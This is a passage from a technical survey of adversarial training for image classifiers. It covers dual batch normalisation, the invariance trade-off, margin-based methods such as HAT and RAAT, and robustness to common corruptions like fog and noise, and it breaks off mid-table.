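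In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on equally weighted clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They duplicated only the batch-normalisation statistics, only the scale and offset, or both. Each network with duplicated parts has a clean branch, trained on the clean images, and a robust branch, trained on the perturbed ones. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

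| Separate parts | Branch tested | Clean, ε = 8/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 8/255 (%) | Clean, ε = 16/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shared | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Both | Clean | 94.91 | 0.10 | 94.18 | 0.00 |
| Both | Robust | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |
| Scale and offset | Clean | 94.74 | 0.04 | 94.30 | 0.00 |
| Scale and offset | Robust | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
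| Statistics | Clean | 89.22 | 42.95 | 86.35 | 0.00 |
| Statistics | Robust | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |

Separate scales and offsets come within two points of full dual batch normalisation in every case. Separate statistics alone do nearly as well for robustness at the smaller budget but much worse at the larger one. This may be because, as in the single-channel example, clean and perturbed images then leave the layer with the same mean and variance, so a shared scale and offset can't adjust a channel for one kind only. With separate scales and offsets, the layer can strengthen a channel for clean images and suppress it for perturbed ones.

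Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating the statistics matters less. But at the smaller budget, the clean branch with separate statistics looks like the best compromise in the table between clean accuracy and robustness. It is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images than the robust branch of dual batch normalisation and only 3.2 points less robust. This advantage disappears at the larger budget of 16/255, and the evidence for it comes from one architecture and one small dataset.

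Xie and Yuille reported, as an exception, that mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation can produce a robust network on ImageNet when the perturbation budget is 8/255, and they cited similar findings for CIFAR-10. At that budget, Zhang and colleagues' shared network reaches 49.75% accuracy against ten-step PGD but only 7.03% against AutoAttack. At least some of the networks reported as exceptions may therefore have seemed robust only because the attacks used to test them were weak.

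### How different are the statistics?

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues normalised perturbed training images with the statistics of clean images, and clean training images with those of perturbed ones. At a budget of 16/255, the branch trained on perturbed images reached 59.56% clean and 22.40% robust accuracy, slightly below the 61.84% and about 23% reached with ordinary dual batch normalisation. If the wrong statistics were the problem, accuracy should have fallen much further.

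The remaining evidence is that Xie and Yuille recorded different means and variances for clean and perturbed inputs, even though both passed through the same filters. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. The clean statistics came from a network using the clean scales and offsets, and the perturbed statistics came from one using the perturbed scales and offsets. Each normalisation layer feeds the next, so different scales and offsets early in the network produce different statistics in later layers, even for identical images.

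When they recomputed the statistics for clean and perturbed images with the same scales and offsets, the difference almost vanished. It returned when they kept the images fixed and switched the scales and offsets. Most of the apparent gap between the domains therefore came from the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers.

The recomputed statistics also work at test time. At 8/255, the robust branch of the dual network scored 46.19% against AutoAttack with statistics from perturbed images and 46.55% with statistics recomputed from clean ones. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the statistics recorded in the clean branch, accuracy fell to 9.16%. The statistics have to match the scales and offsets in use, but it makes little difference whether they come from clean or perturbed images.

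In a standard network, perturbed images shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. But noise of 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack of that size lowered it to zero. So a small change in the statistics doesn't mean that the features of perturbed images are close to those of clean ones. Channel means and variances, like MMD in the example of two swapped images, can stay the same while individual images move to the wrong side of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues' result rules out a large gap in the quantities that batch normalisation uses, but there could still be a gap elsewhere in feature space.

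### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives one network two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness. Under this two-task hypothesis, separate normalisation layers help because they give each task some parameters of its own, and separating other parameters by task should also help.

To test this, they shared all the normalisation layers and gave the network two final linear classifiers. At a budget of 16/255, the clean classifier reached 91.43% clean accuracy. The robust classifier reached 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% accuracy against AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy was lower than the roughly 23% from dual batch normalisation but far higher than the fully shared network's 0.48%.

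They then kept everything shared and added a penalty for giving different predictions to an image and its perturbed copy, much as TRADES does. Robust accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, so using a single set of normalisation statistics computed from a mixture of clean and perturbed images evidently does not prevent robustness. But clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, so making the shared network robust brought back the loss of clean accuracy that it had previously avoided.

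The two-task hypothesis fits these results better than the two-domain hypothesis does, but it is also easier to support, because almost any parameter that helped when duplicated would count as evidence for it. It also doesn't explain why the tasks conflict. A fuller explanation would require examining the gradients of the two losses, which may push the shared weights in different directions.

### Networks without batch statistics

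If batch statistics caused most of the loss of clean accuracy, removing batch normalisation should prevent most of that loss. NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training), the method in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removes the normalisation layers from ResNet-50 and trains the network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. On ImageNet it reached 74.06% clean accuracy, 2.00 points below standard training, while adversarial training with batch normalisation reached 59.28%. Accuracy under PGD was 23.56% with NoFrost and 13.57% with batch normalisation.

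Rebuffi and colleagues note that NoFrost's robustness suffers under stronger attacks, so these figures support the two-domain hypothesis less strongly than they appear to. Mixed training with shared normalisation also produces high clean accuracy and robustness that falls under stronger attacks. Xie and Yuille's mixed-trained ResNet-152 kept its batch normalisation and still came within 0.9 points of standard clean accuracy. Much of NoFrost's accuracy may therefore come from the clean images in its training, and some of its apparent robustness may come from the choice of attack.

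Removing batch normalisation could also help for a reason unrelated to mixing, by making networks depend less on non-robust features. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Philipp Benz and colleagues that batch normalisation increases this dependence.

Vision transformers provide a cleaner test because they use layer normalisation, so there are no batch statistics to mix. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ViT-B16, a transformer with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. A transformer splits an image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and adds a learned classification token that exchanges information with the others. Some of their networks had two versions of the classification token, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, and shared all other parameters. The second version adds 768 parameters. They measured robust accuracy against 40 steps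 of PGD.

| Training of ViT-B16 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.64 | 0 |
| Perturbed images only | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Mixed, everything shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Mixed, two tokens, clean token in use | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Mixed, two tokens, robust token in use | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Training on perturbed images alone lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points, and batch statistics can't have caused any of this loss. Like the ResNets, the network trained on both clean and perturbed images with everything shared had nearly standard clean accuracy and no robustness. Using separate scales and offsets in the layer normalisation gave almost the same results as using separate tokens, and so did using separate versions of the layer that turns patches into tokens. The benefit of AdvProp evidently doesn't depend on normalisation.

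With its clean token, the two-token network also scored 0.9 points higher than standard training. The same method raised clean accuracy on seven smaller datasets too, for example from 94.63% to 97.07% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. But when Rebuffi and colleagues replaced their two-step attack on ImageNet with single-step ones, the clean token scored 81.0% to 81.3%, below standard training, and the robust token gave no robustness. They suspect that the single-step perturbations stopped fooling the network during training, so it learned nothing useful from them.

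### What normalisation explains

Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 trained only on perturbed images, which lost 16.6 points of clean accuracy, gives the most direct estimate of the effect of normalisation in convolutional networks. They froze its convolutional filters and retrained only the normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering almost two thirds of the loss. The filters had therefore kept much of the information needed to classify clean images, but the remaining layers had not used it. Retraining the normalisation layers of a standard network on perturbed images gave a robust accuracy of 0%.

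Mismatched statistics did not necessarily cause two thirds of the loss, because retraining also changed the scales and offsets. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these changes had most of the effect, although nobody has repeated their recalculation on this network. Xie and Yuille also don't report how much robustness the retrained network kept. In the experiments with two branches, normalisation layers trained on clean images usually gave almost no robustness.

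Separate normalisation helps much less when a network has to be accurate and robust with the same settings. The robust branch of Xie and Yuille's dual network had 64.4% clean accuracy, 2.1 points more than the perturbed-only network, but was about one point less robust. The gain is an eighth of the lost clean accuracy, and it may come from training on clean images rather than from normalising them separately. The variances in training batches also didn't always match the running averages used for testing, so Xie and Yuille switched to the running averages for the last ten epochs of training. Robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points, but clean accuracy stayed at about 62%.

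Training ResNets on clean and perturbed images together causes a smaller loss of accuracy, 1 to 3 points. Sharing normalisation layers explains most of this loss, since using separate layers for the two kinds of image removes it. However, separate layers only work if the right set is chosen for each image, and an attacker's images don't come labelled as perturbed. The network is accurate but vulnerable to attack when it uses the clean layers, and when it uses the robust layers it still loses most of the clean accuracy that is lost in ordinary adversarial training.

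## Does adversarial training demand too much invariance?

Adversarial training teaches a network to give every point within the perturbation budget the same label as the original image. This requirement may be too strict, which would explain why a network that has to be accurate and robust with the same settings loses clean accuracy. The budget may be large enough to turn one class into another. Training may also hold the prediction constant well beyond the budget, where robustness doesn't require it. Or the perturbed images may be unlike any in the test set, so learning to classify them makes the task harder without helping on clean inputs. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and the evidence for them is uneven.

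### Perturbations that change the right answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways to fail within a budget. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction but not the true label. An invariance adversarial example changes the true label but not the prediction. If O(x) is the label that people give an input x of class y, the smallest change that creates a different class has size

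$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

where ⊥ stands for "no recognisable class". A network that keeps its prediction constant over a budget larger than ε*(x) must be wrong somewhere inside it. A smaller budget avoids this but leaves the network exposed to larger changes that people would ignore. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same length leaves the bird intact. No single ℓ2 budget can treat both correctly.

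Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each test digit, their program searched for the nearest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the digit more like that image, within the budget. The researchers also altered some digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

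On digits that people relabelled after perturbations of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. One defence was proven to have at least 87% accuracy under any perturbation up to 0.4, yet it matched the human labels on only 63% of the program's images (60% in the paper's introduction) and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label even when people now see another digit.

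The samples are small, but networks trained with larger budgets consistently did worse on the relabelled digits. This difference doesn't appear in clean accuracy, since every network in the comparison scored 99% on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by "overly robust" features, which predict the label in a tidy dataset but stay the same under changes that ought to alter the label. The number of bright pixels, for example, predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and remains predictive under an ℓ∞ change of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a figure an 8. On MNIST, then, excessive invariance causes errors on unusual inputs but can't explain a loss of accuracy on the test set.

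Demanding too much invariance could lower clean accuracy on harder datasets if perturbing the training images makes their labels wrong. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10. The raters in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues had trouble even at 8/255. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Xie and Yuille trained at that budget, so part of their network's 16.6-point loss may come from images that no longer matched their labels.

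In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object that the adversary in the provable trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues may change the true label, by which they mean the most probable class under the data distribution. It does so in the example with 10,000 weak features. After the attack, the weak features of a typical input favour the other class by odds of e¹⁸ to 1, while the strong feature favours the original class by only 19 to 1. A clean input with those features would belong to the other class with odds of about 3.5 million to one. One can still want the original label, since the attacker started from an object of that class, but the theorem then describes the clean accuracy lost by resisting an adversary who can make one class statistically identical to the other.

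### When the right answer is only less certain

A perturbation can also make the original label less likely without replacing it. Suppose 90% of images are at position 0, where 90% are cats and the rest dogs, and 10% are at position 1, where 40% are cats. The most accurate classifier predicts "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 1, with an error of 13%. If an adversary can move any image between the two positions, that classifier's robust error is 100%, and the best robust classifier predicts "cat" everywhere. Its clean error is 15%, and the two-point increase comes entirely from requiring the same prediction at both positions.

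In 2022, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed to change the definition of robust error instead. The usual definition compares the prediction at the perturbed point x′ with the label distribution at the original point x. Theirs compares it with the label distribution at x′ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\Big] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(y\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

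In the example, the target at position 1 becomes 40% cat whichever image the adversary moved there, so a classifier that outputs the true probabilities has zero robust error and loses no accuracy. Because p(y | x′) is unknown for real images, Pang and colleagues replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the training loss with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which bounds the error of using the original target instead of p(y | x′). The new definition removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy by construction, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier resists attacks in the ordinary sense, so the trained networks still need testing with AutoAttack.

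### Margins wider than the budget

An image's margin in a given direction is how far it can move that way before the prediction changes. Robustness requires a margin of at least ε. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin along certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to this excess. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the problem grows with ε and is worst for images near the decision boundary, whose perturbed versions end up among natural images of another class.

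For instance, suppose the attack budget is 8 units and an image becomes a different object once it has moved 14 units in the attack direction. A network whose boundary lies at 20 misclassifies everything between 14 and 20. Any boundary between 8 and 14 would be just as robust at this budget and would avoid these errors.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, pulls the boundary back. It takes the perturbation δ that the attack has found, doubles it, and gives the result a new label ŷ, the class that a standard network assigns to x + δ. It then adds one term to the TRADES loss,

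$$\gamma\, L\big(f_\theta(x+2\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

with a weight γ. In the example, the helper image sits at 16 with the other class's label, which pushes the boundary below 16 and removes most of the error. To a person the helper usually still shows the original object, so its label is wrong in the ordinary sense. The standard network's accurate but fragile boundary serves as a rough guide to where the other class begins. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, use helper examples that cost little extra computation, and report higher clean accuracy from them when added to several defences against robust overfitting.

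Friendly adversarial training, by Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues, changes the attack but keeps the training loss the same. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as PGD with early stopping. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has begun to misclassify an image, and can move the image far past the decision boundary. The friendly version stops near the boundary. If three steps out of ten are enough to fool the network, training uses an image from about that point. A related method starts training with few PGD steps and adds more as the network learns to resist them.

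Bai and colleagues say that such methods improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness, but the results they tabulate come from PGD and similar attacks. Training with a milder attack is also partly equivalent to training with a smaller perturbation budget, so a fair comparison of clean accuracy needs models with equal accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Perturbations that leave the data

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. If a few parameters, such as the slant and thickness of a letter, can describe them, they lie on a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. A regular attack changes pixels freely and may move an image off this surface. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that stays on the surface and keeps its true label as the most probable class, but that the network misclassifies.

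They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly: the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. After attacking a classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each perturbed image. It was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, using a crude approximation of the manifold.

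To find on-manifold examples, Stutz and colleagues perturbed the parameters z behind an image and used a decoder to turn them back into pixels. Training on these examples solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),\, y_n\big)$$

The attack can now slant a letter or thicken its strokes, but it can't scatter grey speckles over the background. It therefore produces a plausible new letter that the network gets wrong, which is the kind of error that lowers test accuracy. Training on that letter with its correct label fixes such errors. With regular adversarial examples, the network has to learn about speckle patterns that never occur in clean images, in addition to the actual task.

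The experiments support this where the manifold is known. On the font dataset, on-manifold training clearly lowered the test error, especially with few training images, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the error fell. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST, where a generative model had to approximate the manifold, and it vanished on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the generative model with worst-case shifts, rotations and similar transformations, the benefit returned on both datasets and was larger than with random transformations. This agrees with the small gain that Raghunathan and colleagues got from worst-case rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10.

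But on-manifold training gives little protection against regular attacks. When Stutz and colleagues combined it with regular adversarial training, they could choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness, but the trade-off remained. They also found that regular adversarial training could match the clean accuracy of standard training with 1.5 to 2 times as many images, which suggests that the extra patterns slow learning rather than prevent it. However, their networks used shared batch normalisation and trained on equal parts clean and perturbed images, a mixture that can keep clean accuracy high for other reasons.

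*TART* (2024) applies the same idea to defence when the manifold is unknown. It estimates which part of a perturbation runs along the manifold, arguing that the part at right angles distorts the decision boundary and lowers accuracy. This differs from the usual defence against regular attacks. Those attacks leave the manifold almost entirely at right angles, at least on the font data, so a method that trains less on such perturbations needs evidence that it still resists them.

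### Conflicting gradients

Futa Waseda and colleagues report gradient conflict in training with invariance penalties, meaning that the gradient of the penalty partly opposes the gradient of the classification loss. Suppose the classification loss has the gradient (2, 0) and the penalty for changing features has the gradient (−1, 1). A small step against their sum, (1, 1), reduces the classification loss only half as much as a step against (2, 0) with the same learning rate, because the penalty pushes the first weight in the opposite direction.

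Their remedy makes the penalty asymmetric. If a feature is 1.0 for a clean image and 0.4 for its perturbed copy, an ordinary penalty on the squared difference pushes both towards the middle, which degrades the clean feature. Waseda and colleagues block the gradient through the clean feature, so the penalty only pushes the perturbed one upwards:

$$\|z'-z\|^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \|h(z')-\mathrm{sg}(z)\|^2$$

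Here z and z′ are the clean and perturbed features, sg marks a value held fixed when computing the gradient, and h is a small extra network that maps perturbed features to clean ones, so the two need not be identical. The method also uses separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed images. The conflict can't disappear completely, because the same weights produce both features, and an update that changes one will usually change the other.

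### Robust Alignment

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to relax the demand for invariance. The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified "boundary samples", training images that the network classified correctly but for which a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, could change the prediction. Reducing the perturbation on these images to 0.8/255, or to nothing, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and the reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

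Wang and colleagues infer that fully perturbing samples near the decision boundary adds noise that complicates the boundary, and that the network's features no longer reflect changes in the input. A simpler explanation may be that few images lie so close to the boundary, and that those that do would probably be misclassified under a full-strength attack however the network was trained.

Their target, also called Robust Alignment, is that features should change in proportion to the perturbation. Halfway along it, each layer's features should have moved half as far as at the end. (A network whose features don't move at all also meets this definition, so it doesn't rule out excessive invariance.) The training method, RAAT, changes two things. It attacks boundary samples with a tenth of the budget, and it adds a consistency penalty. For the penalty, it crops and flips an image in two ways, attacks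 both versions, and blends the attacked images in a random proportion β. The prediction for the blend should match the same blend of the two clean predictions:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(f_\theta\big(\beta \dot x' + (1-\beta)\ddot x'\big)\,\Big\|\,\beta f_\theta(\dot x)+(1-\beta)f_\theta(\ddot x)\Big)$$

The dots mark the two versions, the primes mark attacked images, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the divergence used in TRADES. The method most often draws β close to 0 or 1, where this term is nearly the same as the TRADES requirement that an attacked image keep its clean prediction. RAAT therefore relaxes invariance less than its motivation suggests.

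The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues ran the methods marked with an asterisk themselves and took the other results from earlier publications, whose training recipes differ. Cons-AT penalises different predictions for two attacked versions of the same image, ADR trains on softened labels, and MMA adapts the budget to each image's margin.

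| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 56.54 | 26.42 |
| RAAT* | 58.53 | 25.65 |
| Cons-AT* | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| Adversarial training* | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| TRADES* | 55.39 | 24.51 |
| HAT | 59.19 | 23.75 |
| MMA | 60.60 | 18.40 |

MMA shows why the choice of attack matters. It has the highest clean accuracy here but is 6.6 points less robust than plain adversarial training. HAT gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy over TRADES and loses 0.8 points of robustness, which is a good tradeoff but doesn't support the claim that HAT loses no robustness. ADR has the same clean accuracy as plain adversarial training and is 1.4 points more robust, as one might expect if hard labels at perturbed points overstate how certain the answer is.

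RAAT beats plain adversarial training on both measures, by 2.0 and 0.6 points. But Cons-AT, which has neither the weaker attack on boundary samples nor the blending, has the same clean accuracy and is only 0.3 points less robust. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT reaches 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, against 83.42% and 47.72% for Cons-AT and 82.92% and 46.74% for adversarial training. The differences from Cons-AT are about as large as the variation between runs. With the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, Cons-AT has the better clean accuracy, 60.84% against 59.89%, at practically the same robustness. (The improvements that Wang and colleagues highlight take the better of RAAT and a second variant separately for each measure, so no single network achieves all of them.)

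The method gives its strongest result when added to ReBAT, an existing defence that also averages the network's weights during training. With a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 0.8 and 0.5 points. Some of the improvement in clean accuracy therefore holds at equal or better robustness under AutoAttack, but it is less than a point. A standard ResNet-18 scores about 94% on CIFAR-10, which is still some 11 points higher.

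## Which image corruptions does adversarial training make worse?

Adversarially trained networks tend to do worse than standard ones on foggy and low-contrast images, and often do better on noisy or blurred ones. This matters because classifiers in use have to handle images degraded by bad weather, cheap lenses and heavy compression. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built two benchmarks that imitate such conditions, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Each applies 15 corruptions to ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They don't target any particular network, but they usually change an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does.

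### Gains and losses in one average

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested Mądry and colleagues' public adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10-C. Its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for a standard network. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) seems to have used the same adversarially trained network but a different standard one. The table shows some of that paper's results, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a network with standard training and a filter that removes fine detail from its input.

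| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard (%) | Adversarial (%) | Standard with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight corruptions and lowered it on seven. Most of the losses are smaller than the 9 points lost on clean images, so the corruptions themselves may not have caused them. Fog is the clear exception, with a loss of 17 points.

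Adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast much more than on clean images only when the corruption is severe. At the mildest level, Ford and colleagues' two networks differed by about 8 points on both contrast and fog, roughly the same as on clean images. At the most severe level, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on contrast and from 76.58% to 44.17% on fog. The average loss on contrast also depends on which standard network is used for comparison. It is about 15 points with Ford and colleagues' network and 5 with Yin and colleagues', while the average loss on fog is 17 or 18 points with either.

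Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy but also raised mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108, which is worse. mCE divides a network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error, here the standard network's, then averages the ratios.

Two rows of the table show how this happens. On brightness, the error rises from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. On shot noise, it falls from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. Average accuracy over the two rises by 3.6 points, but the average ratio is 1.54, or 54% worse than the baseline. The ratio gives more weight to corruptions that the standard network already handles well, and adversarial training raises the error on most of those.

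### Why a small budget helps against large noise

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, more than three times as far as the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Ford and colleagues explain with a linear classifier why training against the smaller change helps with the larger one. Only the part of the noise that points towards the decision boundary matters, and its size doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If an image lies at a distance d from the boundary and the noise has standard deviation σ, the error rate is

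$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% means that the boundary is only 0.23 away. If training doubles that distance, the error rate falls to about two in a million.

Ford and colleagues found that real networks followed this relation fairly closely on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on MNIST. On MNIST images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, the adversarially trained network had 78.2% accuracy and the standard one 96.9%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes but doesn't help when noise pushes a pixel past the threshold between the two.

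### Low and high frequencies

Distance to the boundary can explain the gains on noise but not the losses on fog. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the frequencies that make up an image. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. For instance, a row of pixels with brightness 98, 102, 98, 102 is a constant 100, which is the lowest frequency, plus an alternation between −2 and +2, which is the highest. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

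The Fourier transform of the difference between the corrupted and original images shows which frequencies a corruption changes. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it contains far more high-frequency energy than a photograph does. Blur removes fine detail, so many blurs change mainly the high frequencies. Fog adds a smooth haze, which is mostly low-frequency. Lowering the contrast pulls each pixel towards the average brightness, so the difference is a faint negative of the photograph and is also mostly low-frequency.

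Yin and colleagues then mapped which frequencies disturb a network. For each frequency, they scaled a wave pattern to a Euclidean length of 4, added it to or subtracted it from 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and recorded the error rate. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Training on images with Gaussian noise had much the same effect. When Yin and colleagues added noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks.

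On this account, adversarial training makes a network ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, so it loses accuracy when a corruption changes the low ones. The filtered network in the table supports this. It had no adversarial training, and removing high frequencies from its input was enough to improve accuracy on noise and blur and lower it on fog and contrast. Removing low frequencies instead lowered accuracy by 14 points on shot noise but only 2 on fog.

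High frequencies also help networks classify clean images. An ImageNet network that received only high frequencies, in images that looked almost blank to a person, still had over 50% accuracy. A network that learns to ignore high frequencies loses information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues made a similar argument about non-robust features.

The frequency maps for adversarial training come from a single CIFAR-10 network, but results on ImageNet give them some support. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, measured how many of an image's high frequencies they could remove before a network misclassified it. Adversarially trained networks needed fewer high frequencies than standard ones.

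### What frequency fails to predict

Yin and colleagues found that training a network with low-frequency noise made it worse at classifying foggy images, even though the noise had the same average strength as fog at each frequency. At the highest fog severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a standard network. The training did make the network more robust to low-frequency wave patterns. If low-frequency corruptions reduce accuracy because the network depends on low frequencies, the training should have helped with both.

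They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because the low ones hold most of a photograph's content. Another likely reason is that a spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so random noise can match the spectrum of fog without looking like fog.

Brightness doesn't fit the frequency account well either. It shifts all the pixels by similar amounts, so it should be among the lowest-frequency corruptions, yet it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.2 points from its clean accuracy. The account works better for high-frequency corruptions than for low-frequency ones, as Yin and colleagues conclude.

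The trade-off between corruptions doesn't seem inevitable. AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations improved accuracy on all but one of the 15 corruptions and raised the average to 86.1%. Clean accuracy was 96.9%, slightly higher than the standard network's.

### Smaller budgets and perceptual distances

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had used robust networks trained with the usual budgets, which were not chosen with corruptions in mind. Kireev et al. trained ResNet-18s with a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with 8/255. Testing only 8/255 would therefore suggest that adversarial training does slight harm, and would miss the 8-point gain at 1/255.

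The budget matters because adversarial training reduces the accuracy lost to corruption but also lowers accuracy on clean images. The standard ResNet-18 lost 20.5 points to corruption, while the one trained at 1/255 lost 10.6 and was only 1.8 points less accurate on clean images. The network that Yin and colleagues tested, trained at 8/255, lost just 6.3 points to corruption, but its clean accuracy was 9 points lower. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was still higher than the standard network's, whereas that was not true of Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 at the same budget, so the architecture and training recipe can also determine the result.

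Kireev and colleagues got slightly more from a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a network rather than by their pixels. Searching for the worst image within such a distance is slow. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the activations directly:

$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\, y\big)$$

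Here φ is the first part of the network and h is the rest. The perturbed activations don't have to correspond to any real image, which makes the search fast. The full method perturbs several layers. The results below use the best budget for each method. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and AugMix trains on blends of transformed images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, corrupted (%) | ImageNet-100, clean (%) | ImageNet-100, corrupted (%) |
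|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
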